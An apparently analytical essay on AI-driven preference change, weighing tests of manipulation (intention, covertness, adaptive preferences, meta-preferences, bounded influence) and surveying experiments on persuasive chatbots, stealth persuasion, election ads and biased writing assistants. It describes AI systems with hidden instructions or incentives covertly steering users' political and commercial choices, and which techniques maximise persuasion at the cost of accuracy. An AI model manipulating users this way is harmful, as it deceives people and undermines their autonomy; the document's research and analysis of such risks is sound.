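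In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. When people hide their views from one another as well as from their rulers, discontent can be widespread but invisible, and a small protest can bring it out all at once. Kuran cited a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them.

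Suppose an AI system has made a town's planning decisions for ten years and nobody now objects in public. Dahl's approach would find no conflict and therefore no sign of power. Lukes would suspect that residents had learned to expect no say. Gaventa would ask whether they had objected early on and lost, and what they would do if the system's supplier went bankrupt. Scott would look for complaints that residents made only among themselves. Kuran would expect many residents to object privately, each believing that the others were content.

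A secret ballot could separate some of these explanations, because it would reveal people who hide their objections, as Scott and Kuran describe, but not people whose preferences had changed. Chen and Yang's students in Beijing reported about as much trust in the government in secret as in the open. This counts against Kuran's explanation in their case but doesn't show whether their trust was well founded. Kuran also argued that hiding objections can change preferences over time, because people who grow up never hearing an objection in public may not think of it themselves.

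### Three cases

Three invented cases are useful for comparing tests of whether a change of preferences is a loss.

- A chatbot that people use for recipes and tax forms has secret instructions to make the governing party look slightly better, and some users come to support it.
- A video feed that engineers tuned only for clicks leaves a viewer uninterested in her town council, as in the earlier click example.
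- A tutoring program shows a bored fourteen-year-old how his town spends its money, and he starts going to council meetings.

Most people would probably object to the chatbot, approve of the tutor and be unsure about the feed. A good test should either explain these reactions or give a reason to revise them.

### Intention and secrecy

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Persuasion and coercion are usually open. The partisan chatbot fits this definition because it exploits its users' trust in an assistant they believe is neutral. The tutor does not manipulate the pupil as long as it gives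 him reasons he can examine.

Such a chatbot is realistic. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs, at least in the short term, while giving everyday advice.

The feed does not meet the definition because nobody meant to make the viewer lose interest in her council. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intention based on the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or on the effects someone could have foreseen. Foreseeability would cover a company that had seen evidence of the effect and carried on, though doing so resembles negligence more than manipulation. It would not cover a company that never looked for such evidence.

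Secrecy is also a disputed requirement. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the counterexample of guilt trips, which can work on people who know what is happening. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who notices the pressure can take it into account, so an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. This reply seems to overestimate people's ability to resist pressure they notice. A user who learned that a party sponsored her chatbot might still drift toward that party.

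Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm of manipulation is a loss of autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock object that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to show the loss of autonomy empirically. Even if the chatbot clearly manipulates its users, researchers would still have to find out how much it damages their autonomy.

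*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses four criteria for manipulation that do not depend on what a human intended. They are whether training rewards a system for changing people (*incentive*), whether the system can be understood as planning to do so (*intent*), whether people are unaware of it (*covertness*) and whether it makes them worse off (*harm*). A feed that gives up clicks now to change a viewer's tastes meets the intent criterion, but a feed that doesn't plan ahead and changes her tastes in the same way by showing her random videos does not. The intent criterion therefore helps engineers find a dangerous design but doesn't measure what the viewer has lost.

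The criteria are hard to apply to the partisan chatbot, because the motive belongs to its owner and training may never have rewarded the software for winning votes. The tutor looks suspicious if harm is not one of the criteria, since a program rewarded for getting pupils interested has an incentive to change them. Yet Carroll and colleagues point out that a mathematics tutor with no such influence would be useless. If harm is included, someone has to decide which changes of mind are harmful, and Carroll and colleagues expect that decision to be politically fraught.

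### Wants that shrink to fit

The philosopher Jon Elster took the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called preferences *adaptive* when people stop wanting what they can't have, through a process they don't notice. As a partial test, he proposed that if someone wants to do something and is free either to do it or not, then necessity did not produce the want.

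The feed's viewer can look up council news whenever she likes, and the chatbot's users can vote for anyone, so neither case involves an adaptive preference in this strict sense. But Elster's idea covers a case that the other tests miss. Suppose the council hands its decisions to an AI system, and residents stop caring about the council because it no longer decides anything. Their loss of influence has itself reduced their wish to have any, even though no one has deceived them or slanted their news. Elster also warned against assuming that rulers cause people's resignation just because the rulers benefit from it.

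In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader considered both what people want and how they came to want it. She was suspicious of preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, were formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. One example is a woman's preference to go hungry so that the men in her family can eat. This standard suits severe deprivation, but the feed would fail it only if an interest in politics were part of basic flourishing, and plenty of people live well without one.

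### Asking the person

If people judge their own changes of preference, the answer depends on when someone asks them. Beforehand, the pupil would have refused lessons about council spending. The viewer is happy with her videos now, and a user whom the chatbot has won over likes the party. So we would object to the tutor if we used people's first preferences, but using their later ones instead would mean accepting the chatbot. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring an AI system when preferences change. They found that each one either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

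Even a system that serves only people's first preferences may change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing only systems that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as no system at all. Under that rule, the bored fourteen-year-old could veto the tutor on behalf of the citizen he might become, and in many cases the system would be allowed only to do nothing.

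*Meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, offer a way around some of these difficulties. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so he might welcome a system that changed his taste. People also care about how their preferences change, which Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call a *preference-change preference* in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. For example, someone may be glad if she was persuaded to support a party but furious if she discovers she was tricked into it.

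This test explains the common reactions better than the other tests do. Most of the chatbot's users would reject its method even if they liked the party. The tutor passes if the pupil wants to understand how things work, even if he finds politics dull. The result for the feed depends on the viewer. A viewer who wishes she followed local news has lost something, but one who has been trying to worry less about it may have got what she wanted.

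The test fails for people with no settled view of how they want to change, which may well include a fourteen-year-old. Asking what someone would want after calm reflection with full information doesn't solve this. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people think their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, so ranking calm reflection above emotion is itself a meta-preference. A system could also change a person's meta-preferences first and then change their other preferences with their permission. Ashton and Franklin consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, but don't know how hard it would be to change them.

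### Distance from a baseline

A test based on distance does not ask anyone to approve of the change. It compares what people want with what they would have wanted without the system, which is the counterfactual baseline. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit of this kind, which they call *bounded influence*. Let *D(t)* be the distance at time *t* between the preferences a person would be expected to have with the system and those she would be expected to have under the baseline. A system is acceptable only if

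*D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T) ≤ B* and *D(t) ≤ δ* at every *t*

*B* is the total influence allowed, and *δ* is the largest gap allowed at any one time. Kanwal and Tran intend *δ* to slow change, but as written it caps the gap, so even a slow change would eventually reach the limit.

Suppose the chatbot raises support for the party by two points in the first month and holds it there for the rest of the year. Over the same year, the feed lowers interest in local politics by one point a month, and the tutor raises it by three points a month. All three changes are measured on 100-point scales, and none would have happened without the systems.

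| Case | Gap after 12 months | Sum of the monthly gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan chatbot | 2 | 24 |
| Feed | 12 | 78 |
| Tutor | 36 | 234 |

If *B* is 100 and *δ* is 15, only the tutor breaks the limits, because distance measures how much someone has changed, and good teaching changes people a lot.

Kanwal and Tran allow for this by letting the baseline vary. They suggest that in education it might be a human tutor, so if a tutor would have interested the boy just as much, the program's influence is zero. But the feed's owner could likewise compare the feed with rival feeds that do just as much damage. Carroll and colleagues had already asked in 2023 whether the absence of a recommender means random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's system or no platform at all. Each choice requires a judgment about what is normal.

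Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination. Under that baseline, the quiescence of residents in the Clear Fork Valley would have counted as natural, and anyone who roused them would have counted as an excessive influence.

### Where the tests disagree

The verdicts below assume that users do not know about the chatbot's instructions and that the baseline in the last row is having no system.

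| Test | Partisan chatbot | Feed | Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional, covert influence | Loss | No loss | No loss |
| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm | Loss, if the owner's aims count | Depends on its planning and on the meaning of harm | No loss |
| Adaptive preferences (Elster) | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Conflict with flourishing (Khader) | No loss | Loss only if flourishing includes politics | No loss |
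| First preferences | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Later preferences | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Meta-preferences | Loss for most users | Depends on the viewer | No loss if he wants to understand |
| Bounded influence | No loss | No loss | Loss |

Intention and covertness identify deliberate manipulation well enough, but they were not meant to detect preference drift. For drift, distance from the baseline and meta-preferences work better together than alone. A large distance is a reason to investigate, and the people affected can then say whether they wanted to change in that way. It would help to ask them before they start using a system as well as afterward, because the system might change their meta-preferences too, and there would otherwise be no record of the old ones.

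### The charge of paternalism

If the viewer likes her videos, it seems arrogant to tell her she should want the council news back. Rulers have often used claims about people's true interests to override what they said they wanted, and Lukes's theory could be used the same way.

A change of preferences can count as a loss when it rests on a mistake about facts. Leiter's *How Are Ideologies False?* distinguishes mistakes about what is good for someone in itself from mistakes about the means to it. A viewer who wants lower rent may not know that the council limits how many flats developers can build. Telling her so corrects a mistake about means without implying anything about what she should want. But this doesn't settle whether there is a loss when someone knows all the facts and still doesn't care about losing influence.

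The best reply is that although she can change her mind about videos any evening, doing so will not bring back the council's powers if it has given them up in the meantime. One can therefore defend her ability to object later without claiming that she ought to object now. Kanwal and Tran similarly argue that a system unsure of what a person wants should keep her options open. This reasoning would justify interrupting her videos to tell her that the council was about to abolish itself, but not banning the feed or making her read council minutes.

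That reply isn't neutral, because it depends on future choices being valuable, and a contented person might gladly give them up for a quiet life. It still rests on a far weaker claim than a theory of her true interests does. Leaving her alone wouldn't be neutral either, since the feed is already affecting what she wants.

The woman used to follow the council and now watches videos. To establish whether she has lost something or her contentment is her own, we would need to know what she would have wanted after three years of seeing other things, and nobody has observed that. Experiments can estimate the average change across a group but can't show which members would have changed anyway. Even if we knew what she would have wanted, we would still have to decide whether to judge the change by her earlier preferences or her current ones.

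## How far chatbots that try to persuade move political opinions

To measure how much a single conversation changes political opinions, researchers tell a chatbot which position to argue, choose at random who talks to it, and compare those people with others who chatted about something neutral. The comparison group shows what people would otherwise have thought, on average. In well over 100,000 such conversations since late 2024, chatbots have moved people's stated opinions by roughly ten points out of 100, far more than campaign advertising does. Researchers disagree mainly about how many people would have such a conversation if nobody paid them to.

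### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. It reports 76,977 participants in three experiments, but Simon puts the number of people at more than 42,000, so many probably took part more than once. The participants, all UK adults, rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the researchers instructed each model to argue for a set position using one of eight strategies. The discussions lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid.

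Across all the setups tested, the conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. A 200-word message from the same model also changed minds, but conversation was 41 percent more persuasive with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52 percent more persuasive with its GPT-4.5. Some changes to the models affected persuasion much more than others.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of the same model (GPT-4o of March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.50 |
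| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (freely available models) | 2.32 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

*Post-training* is the further training that a company gives a model after training it on a large body of text. The second model in the table was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies change people's minds. At each turn it chose among at least 12 candidate replies. This raised the effect of a small version of Llama from about six points to nine, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that small can often run on a laptop, so a group could use one to persuade people without a large company's cooperation.

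Personalization did little to make the models more persuasive, even when the researchers gave them a participant's age, party, ideology and reasons for her view. This counts against the common fear that AI will find the one argument each voter is vulnerable to. But the models had only the information collected in a short survey, and a chatbot that someone has confided in for years would have far more.

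Models told to supply information moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques popular with campaigners, *deep canvassing* (which relies on listening and shared experience) and *moral reframing* (which fits an argument to the listener's values), did worse than that simple instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

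The researchers checked 466,769 of these claims, mostly with an AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81 percent accurate. But the setups that persuaded best were usually less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who started out opposed, but that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

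Inaccuracy itself did not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Someone who wanted only to win arguments would therefore not need to lie, but would also have no reason to check whether the model's claims were accurate.

### Candidates and ballot measures

A 2025 *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change views of presidential candidates, which most people hold more strongly than views on policy details. About two months before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to PCtipp's *KI-Chatbots können Wahlen stark beeinflussen*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points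 toward him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

The same experiment produced shifts of about ten points before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people). According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), senior author David Rand told AFP that roughly one in ten participants in those countries changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. He added that changing a voting intention is not the same as changing a vote.

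Lin and colleagues also ran a smaller US experiment on legalizing psychedelics, which moved opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* The American results fit the earlier finding that persuasion works better on ballot measures than on well-known candidates. But they don't explain why Canadians and Poles moved so much further than Americans, since Canadian and Polish voters also had party labels and a campaign to guide them.

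The chatbots did more to win over opponents than to mobilize supporters, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a scholarly commentary on the study. Of 27 strategies the researchers identified in the conversations, supplying factual information was among the best predictors of success, and the chatbots were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Rand thinks they reproduced a pattern in their training data.

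In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, though some models persuaded better than others. Kalla's earlier field experiments with David Broockman had given him little reason to expect such large effects.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

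Advertisements are a low standard of comparison. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The 6,923 participants did not know whether they were talking with a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

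| Human persuader | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Eight hours of coaching did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive. The coaching tool let them question the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person.

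AI's lead seems to come largely from writing faster. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write each 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Under those limits, they also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

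The format suited AI because canvassers, who normally talk to people face to face, had to type, and nobody could paste in prepared text. AI's lead might be smaller in speech, where it can't deliver 300 words at once. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes an experiment in which AI agents with lifelike voices phoned 4,300 people and tried to change their views on a political topic. All the agents had the same instructions, but some sounded male and others female. The voice's gender made no overall difference, though female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they argued positions that clash with gender stereotypes. Persuasion by phone therefore depends on more than the content of an argument, but the experiment didn't compare AI voices with human callers.

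It is also uncertain how many facts a conversation needs to change someone's mind. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The effect was much weaker when the AI could not use evidence or reasoned counterargument. Keeping the AI's replies short halved their length and cut the number of claims by about a third, but did not weaken the effect. So facts seem necessary, at least against conspiracy theories, but a moderate number may be enough.

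These results fit poorly with the definition of persuasion as giving reasons that a person can inspect and reject, because few people could inspect a chatbot's reasons in time, even if they could reject them in principle. In the 2026 study, a typical conversation with AI lasted about 14 minutes and contained 37 claims, or one every 23 seconds, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which were false. Participants whose chatbots made more false claims were hardly more likely to think the chatbot had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05).

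### How much remains later

Much of the effect fades within a month. One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Rand told AFP that about a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month, and that effects this durable are comparatively rare in social science.

In the longest follow-up, 2,782 participants from the 2026 study rated the same issues again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15 percent of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for the charity Save the Children as the canvassers did, but that effect had disappeared when participants got another chance to donate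 about four and a half months later.

An effect of 1.9 points most of a year after one short conversation is still remarkable. It also suggests that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Nobody has yet established whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or only restore what had faded.

### Labels and warnings

Knowing that AI wrote an argument does little to make it less persuasive. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written policy arguments that were labeled as the work of an AI system, labeled as the work of a human expert, or left unlabeled. Support for the policies shifted by nearly ten points in all three groups, although over 90 percent of those who saw a label believed it.

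A warning about the conversation may help more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some people read a general warning before talking with a model that tried to change their views. One version of the warning also described that model's specific motives. But in the conspiracy experiments, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. The two results are compatible if a warning works only when it gives people a reason to distrust what they are about to read, because knowing that someone wants to persuade you is no reason to doubt evidence that looks good.

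### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss whatever the researchers chose. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion forces exposure in this way. Outside experiments, users choose the topic, and they mostly want help with things other than politics.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group had a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups had an ordinary chatbot, and the third group then had one conversation in which AI openly tried to persuade them.

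Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. On a two-option question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, 0.36 SD is nine points, about the same as in the survey experiments. These participants were therefore no harder to persuade than other people once they had the conversation.

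Kalla thinks the gap exists because chatbots cannot force users into conversations that openly try to persuade them, and concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. The study is the best evidence so far for the skeptics, because it compares both kinds of persuasion in one experiment.

The gap may have arisen because the subject came up too rarely. Few of the chatbot conversations that Zu classified touched on politics, and a single economic policy would come up much less often. If it came up for one participant in ten, and the hidden argument moved those people by 0.34 SD, the average effect across the group would be 0.034 SD, even though the argument worked about as well as open persuasion on those who heard it. Alternatively, the subject may have come up often, but the chatbot could fit only a fact or two into an answer about something else. In that case,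 hidden persuasion would be weak even among the people it reached.

Secrecy is probably not the reason. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book with the help of either a search engine or an AI agent. The researchers had designated a fifth of the books as sponsored without telling participants. Persuasion by the AI agents nearly tripled how often people picked a sponsored book. But everyone in that experiment was already choosing a book, so the AI agents didn't have to wait for the subject to come up. People also care much less about which novel they read than about their politics.

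Timing may also explain some of the gap. An open conversation has its largest effect right after it ends. If an effect of 0.36 SD faded at the rate found in the September 2026 follow-up, only about 0.05 SD would remain after several months, and a chatbot that kept up its hidden persuasion might by then have nearly as much effect.

The small estimated effect, 0.034 SD, is also imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size, the margin of error would be roughly 0.09 SD either way, though adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would narrow it. The true effect could be zero or around 0.1 SD.

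The experiment covered one policy for eight weeks, and its chatbot waited for users to raise the subject. The owner of a popular chatbot could slant its answers on fifty subjects, have it leave out some news altogether, or have it bring up a subject unprompted, as Grok did with South Africa. But Kalla's chatbot always argued against the user's view, which gave it the most room to change the user's mind. An owner who pushed everyone in one direction would direct much of that effort at people who already agreed.

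### The 2026 midterm elections

Campaigns used AI on a large scale in the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that spending on AI-generated ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. Shortly before the vote, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified nearly 300 such ads, mostly from Republicans. In Texas, the campaign of Republican Ken Paxton released a video showing an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Talarico won his race, and Democrats overall won by a landslide.

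In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that persuasion in experiments does not carry over to the real world. He estimates that Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of the spending, and reasons that if their advertisements had worked, they should have gained late in the campaign and beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

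An election result is weak evidence either way, because nobody knows how the same election would have gone without the advertisements, and Republicans might have lost by more. The polling error also has many possible causes, and it is large enough to hide a real effect. At $100 per voter persuaded, the price Simon cites for traditional methods, the $187 million would have won over 1.87 million people. If 110 million people voted, that is 1.7 percent of them, and if they had all switched sides, the margin between the parties would have changed by 3.4 points. Even this generous estimate is smaller than the polling error.

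The advertisements were also videos rather than conversations. Many used AI to alter real footage or show scenes too absurd to believe, and voters may have resented them as manipulative, according to reporting that CNA cites. Their failure is better evidence about bad videos than about chatbots. The sum was also modest compared with the $1.9 billion that campaigns spent on online political advertising in 2024, a figure from AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*.

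Foreign influence campaigns support the skeptics more directly, because they seem to have failed before they had a chance to persuade anyone. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Tadepalli notes that none of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report on such operations got past the second level of a six-level scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But covert campaigns that succeed are also harder to find.

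### What it costs to reach a voter

A few midterm campaigns used chatbots, mostly by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent over 3 million texts that led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7 percent of the voters it contacted replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At most about one in 300 contacted voters therefore stayed that long, though they gave the chatbot far more time than paid study participants usually do.

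Campaigns might do better with better chatbots. A partner at Vector told CBS News that the firm had trained its AI to deep canvass, one of the techniques that did worse than a simple instruction to persuade in the 2025 experiments. Campaigns could easily switch to the simple instruction, but that would not make more people reply. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people in the United States and Britain judge political outreach more harshly when it aims to persuade and when AI carries it out, so a campaign that sent more such texts might lose goodwill.

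These response rates help explain why persuading one voter with AI costs as much as $48 to $75, according to an estimate Simon cites. Suppose a text costs three cents, an invented figure. At 86 texts per conversation, each conversation costs $2.58. If one conversation in 25 changes a vote, the rate at which Americans in the *Nature* study changed their intentions, each changed vote costs about $65. If only a third of those changes last a month, each lasting change costs nearly $200.

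Doubling either the model's persuasiveness or the share of people who reply would halve that price. Companies have a fairly clear idea of how to make models more persuasive, but nobody has found a reliable way to get strangers to answer political texts.

### From one conversation to an electorate

Let *s* be the average shift among people who have a persuasive conversation, *r* the share of the electorate who have one, and *p* the share of the shift that persists. The average shift across the whole electorate is

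*s × r × p*

If conversations move people by 10 points, reach 5 percent of the electorate and keep 40 percent of their effect, the average shift across the electorate is 10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.2 points. The table compares this with other cases. The last row shows Kalla's result converted to points, again using a standard deviation of 25, on the assumption that the effect lasts as long as the hidden persuasion does.

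| Case | Shift among those reached (points) | Share reached | Share persisting | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 5% | 40% | 0.2 |
| The same, up to ten months later | 10 | 5% | 15% | 0.08 |
| Texting, with one conversation per 86 voters | 10 | 1.2% | 40% | 0.05 |
| Everyone has one conversation | 10 | 100% | 40% | 4 |
| Hidden persuasion by a chatbot that half the electorate uses | 0.85 | 50% | 100% | 0.4 |

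The two sides mostly agree about *s* in an assigned conversation, and follow-up surveys have measured *p*, but they disagree about *r*. Simon and Tadepalli think it will stay small because people ignore political messages. Hackenburg and colleagues also list reach among the barriers to AI persuasion, and note that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness. But they observe that campaigns already use AI to talk with voters, that hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, and that companies controlling the strongest models could decide which positions those models argue for.

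Such a company already has the reach that campaigns lack. Kalla's experiment suggests that hiding its purpose would remove most of the effect per person, but the last row shows that a tiny effect on half the electorate can add up to more than a large effect on 5 percent. The true value of the 0.4 points could be zero, or more than one point if the effect is near the top of the margin of error.

Most of these averages are very small. The 0.2 points in the starting example is less than 0.01 SD and would hardly ever matter in Granovetter's model of crowds. If everyone had one conversation, the 4 points would be 0.16 SD, about the size of the shift that stalled the riot in the earlier example. But these experiments measured opinions about policies and candidates, and none had a chatbot argue that citizens should accept less say over their government. The petition experiments also showed that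 a change of opinion is a poor guide to whether people will act.

Persuasive chatbots could reach more people without any campaign paying for it, because people increasingly bring political questions to chatbots themselves. Luettgau and colleagues put the share of eligible British voters who did so at up to 13 percent. If those chatbots had argued for one side as effectively as the ones in the experiments, the average shift would have been about half a point. But someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has already raised the subject, so the chatbot would not have to wait for it to come up, as Kalla's did.

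## How far AI systems shift opinions without trying to

A chatbot can change opinions even if nobody has told it to persuade anyone, because any answer stresses some facts and leaves out others. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two protests. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 campaign by university students for courses on the history and culture of students of color.

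Some participants read Wikipedia's accounts. Others read accounts by GPT-4o, which the researchers had either told to write as a historian and teacher or deliberately given a liberal or conservative slant. All the accounts were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

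| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no slant requested | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The ordinary GPT-4o accounts shifted opinion as much as if one reader in ten had moved one step in the liberal direction. This effect was half that of the deliberate liberal slant and about as large as that of the conservative one. GPT-4o also tended to give liberal accounts of many similar events, even under simpler instructions.

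The result is fragile, however. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the ordinary accounts had no significant effect on any of them. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further statistical test moderately favored no effect in each group. Wikipedia is also not a neutral standard, so the experiment shows that the two sources differ but not which one is slanted. Participants answered right after reading, so it is unknown how long the effect lasted.

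If the effect is real, it made readers slightly more favorable to strikes, which is the opposite of pacifying them. Other models, or the same model in another language, could have the opposite effect.

### Writing with AI

AI can also change how a citizen's opinions look to other people. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each. A 2025 version of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, usually slightly, and preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases. About 10,000 other people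 rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

When writers used AI, they came across as more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100), more optimistic (9.6 points) and more extreme in their politics (4.5 points), but less angry (3.7 points). They also seemed more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded sure gained fewer than three. The changes were about half as large when the AI model worked from a full paragraph.

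Röttger and colleagues suggest that changes in emotional tone could suppress mobilization around genuine grievances, though they did not measure this. A council that receives a hundred calm, fluent letters about a closed clinic may underestimate how angry residents are, and residents who read one another's posts may make the same mistake. But the AI-written paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the human-written ones did, so AI could help a grievance spread while making it look milder.

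Warning people made no reliable difference to how often they edited the AI text or preferred it. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the apparent extremism. Having software choose the least distorted of several drafts cut the extremism by 55 percent, but writers then preferred the AI version in 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent. A company that reduced the distortion this way would be offering a product its customers liked less.

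An assistant can also change what the writer herself thinks. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which an AI assistant suggested completions as they wrote. The researchers slanted the suggestions toward one side of issues including the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterward, participants' attitudes had moved toward the assistant's position. Scientific American reports that this happened even to people who used none of the suggested text. Most participants did not realize that the suggestions were slanted, according to *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier account of the same experiments.

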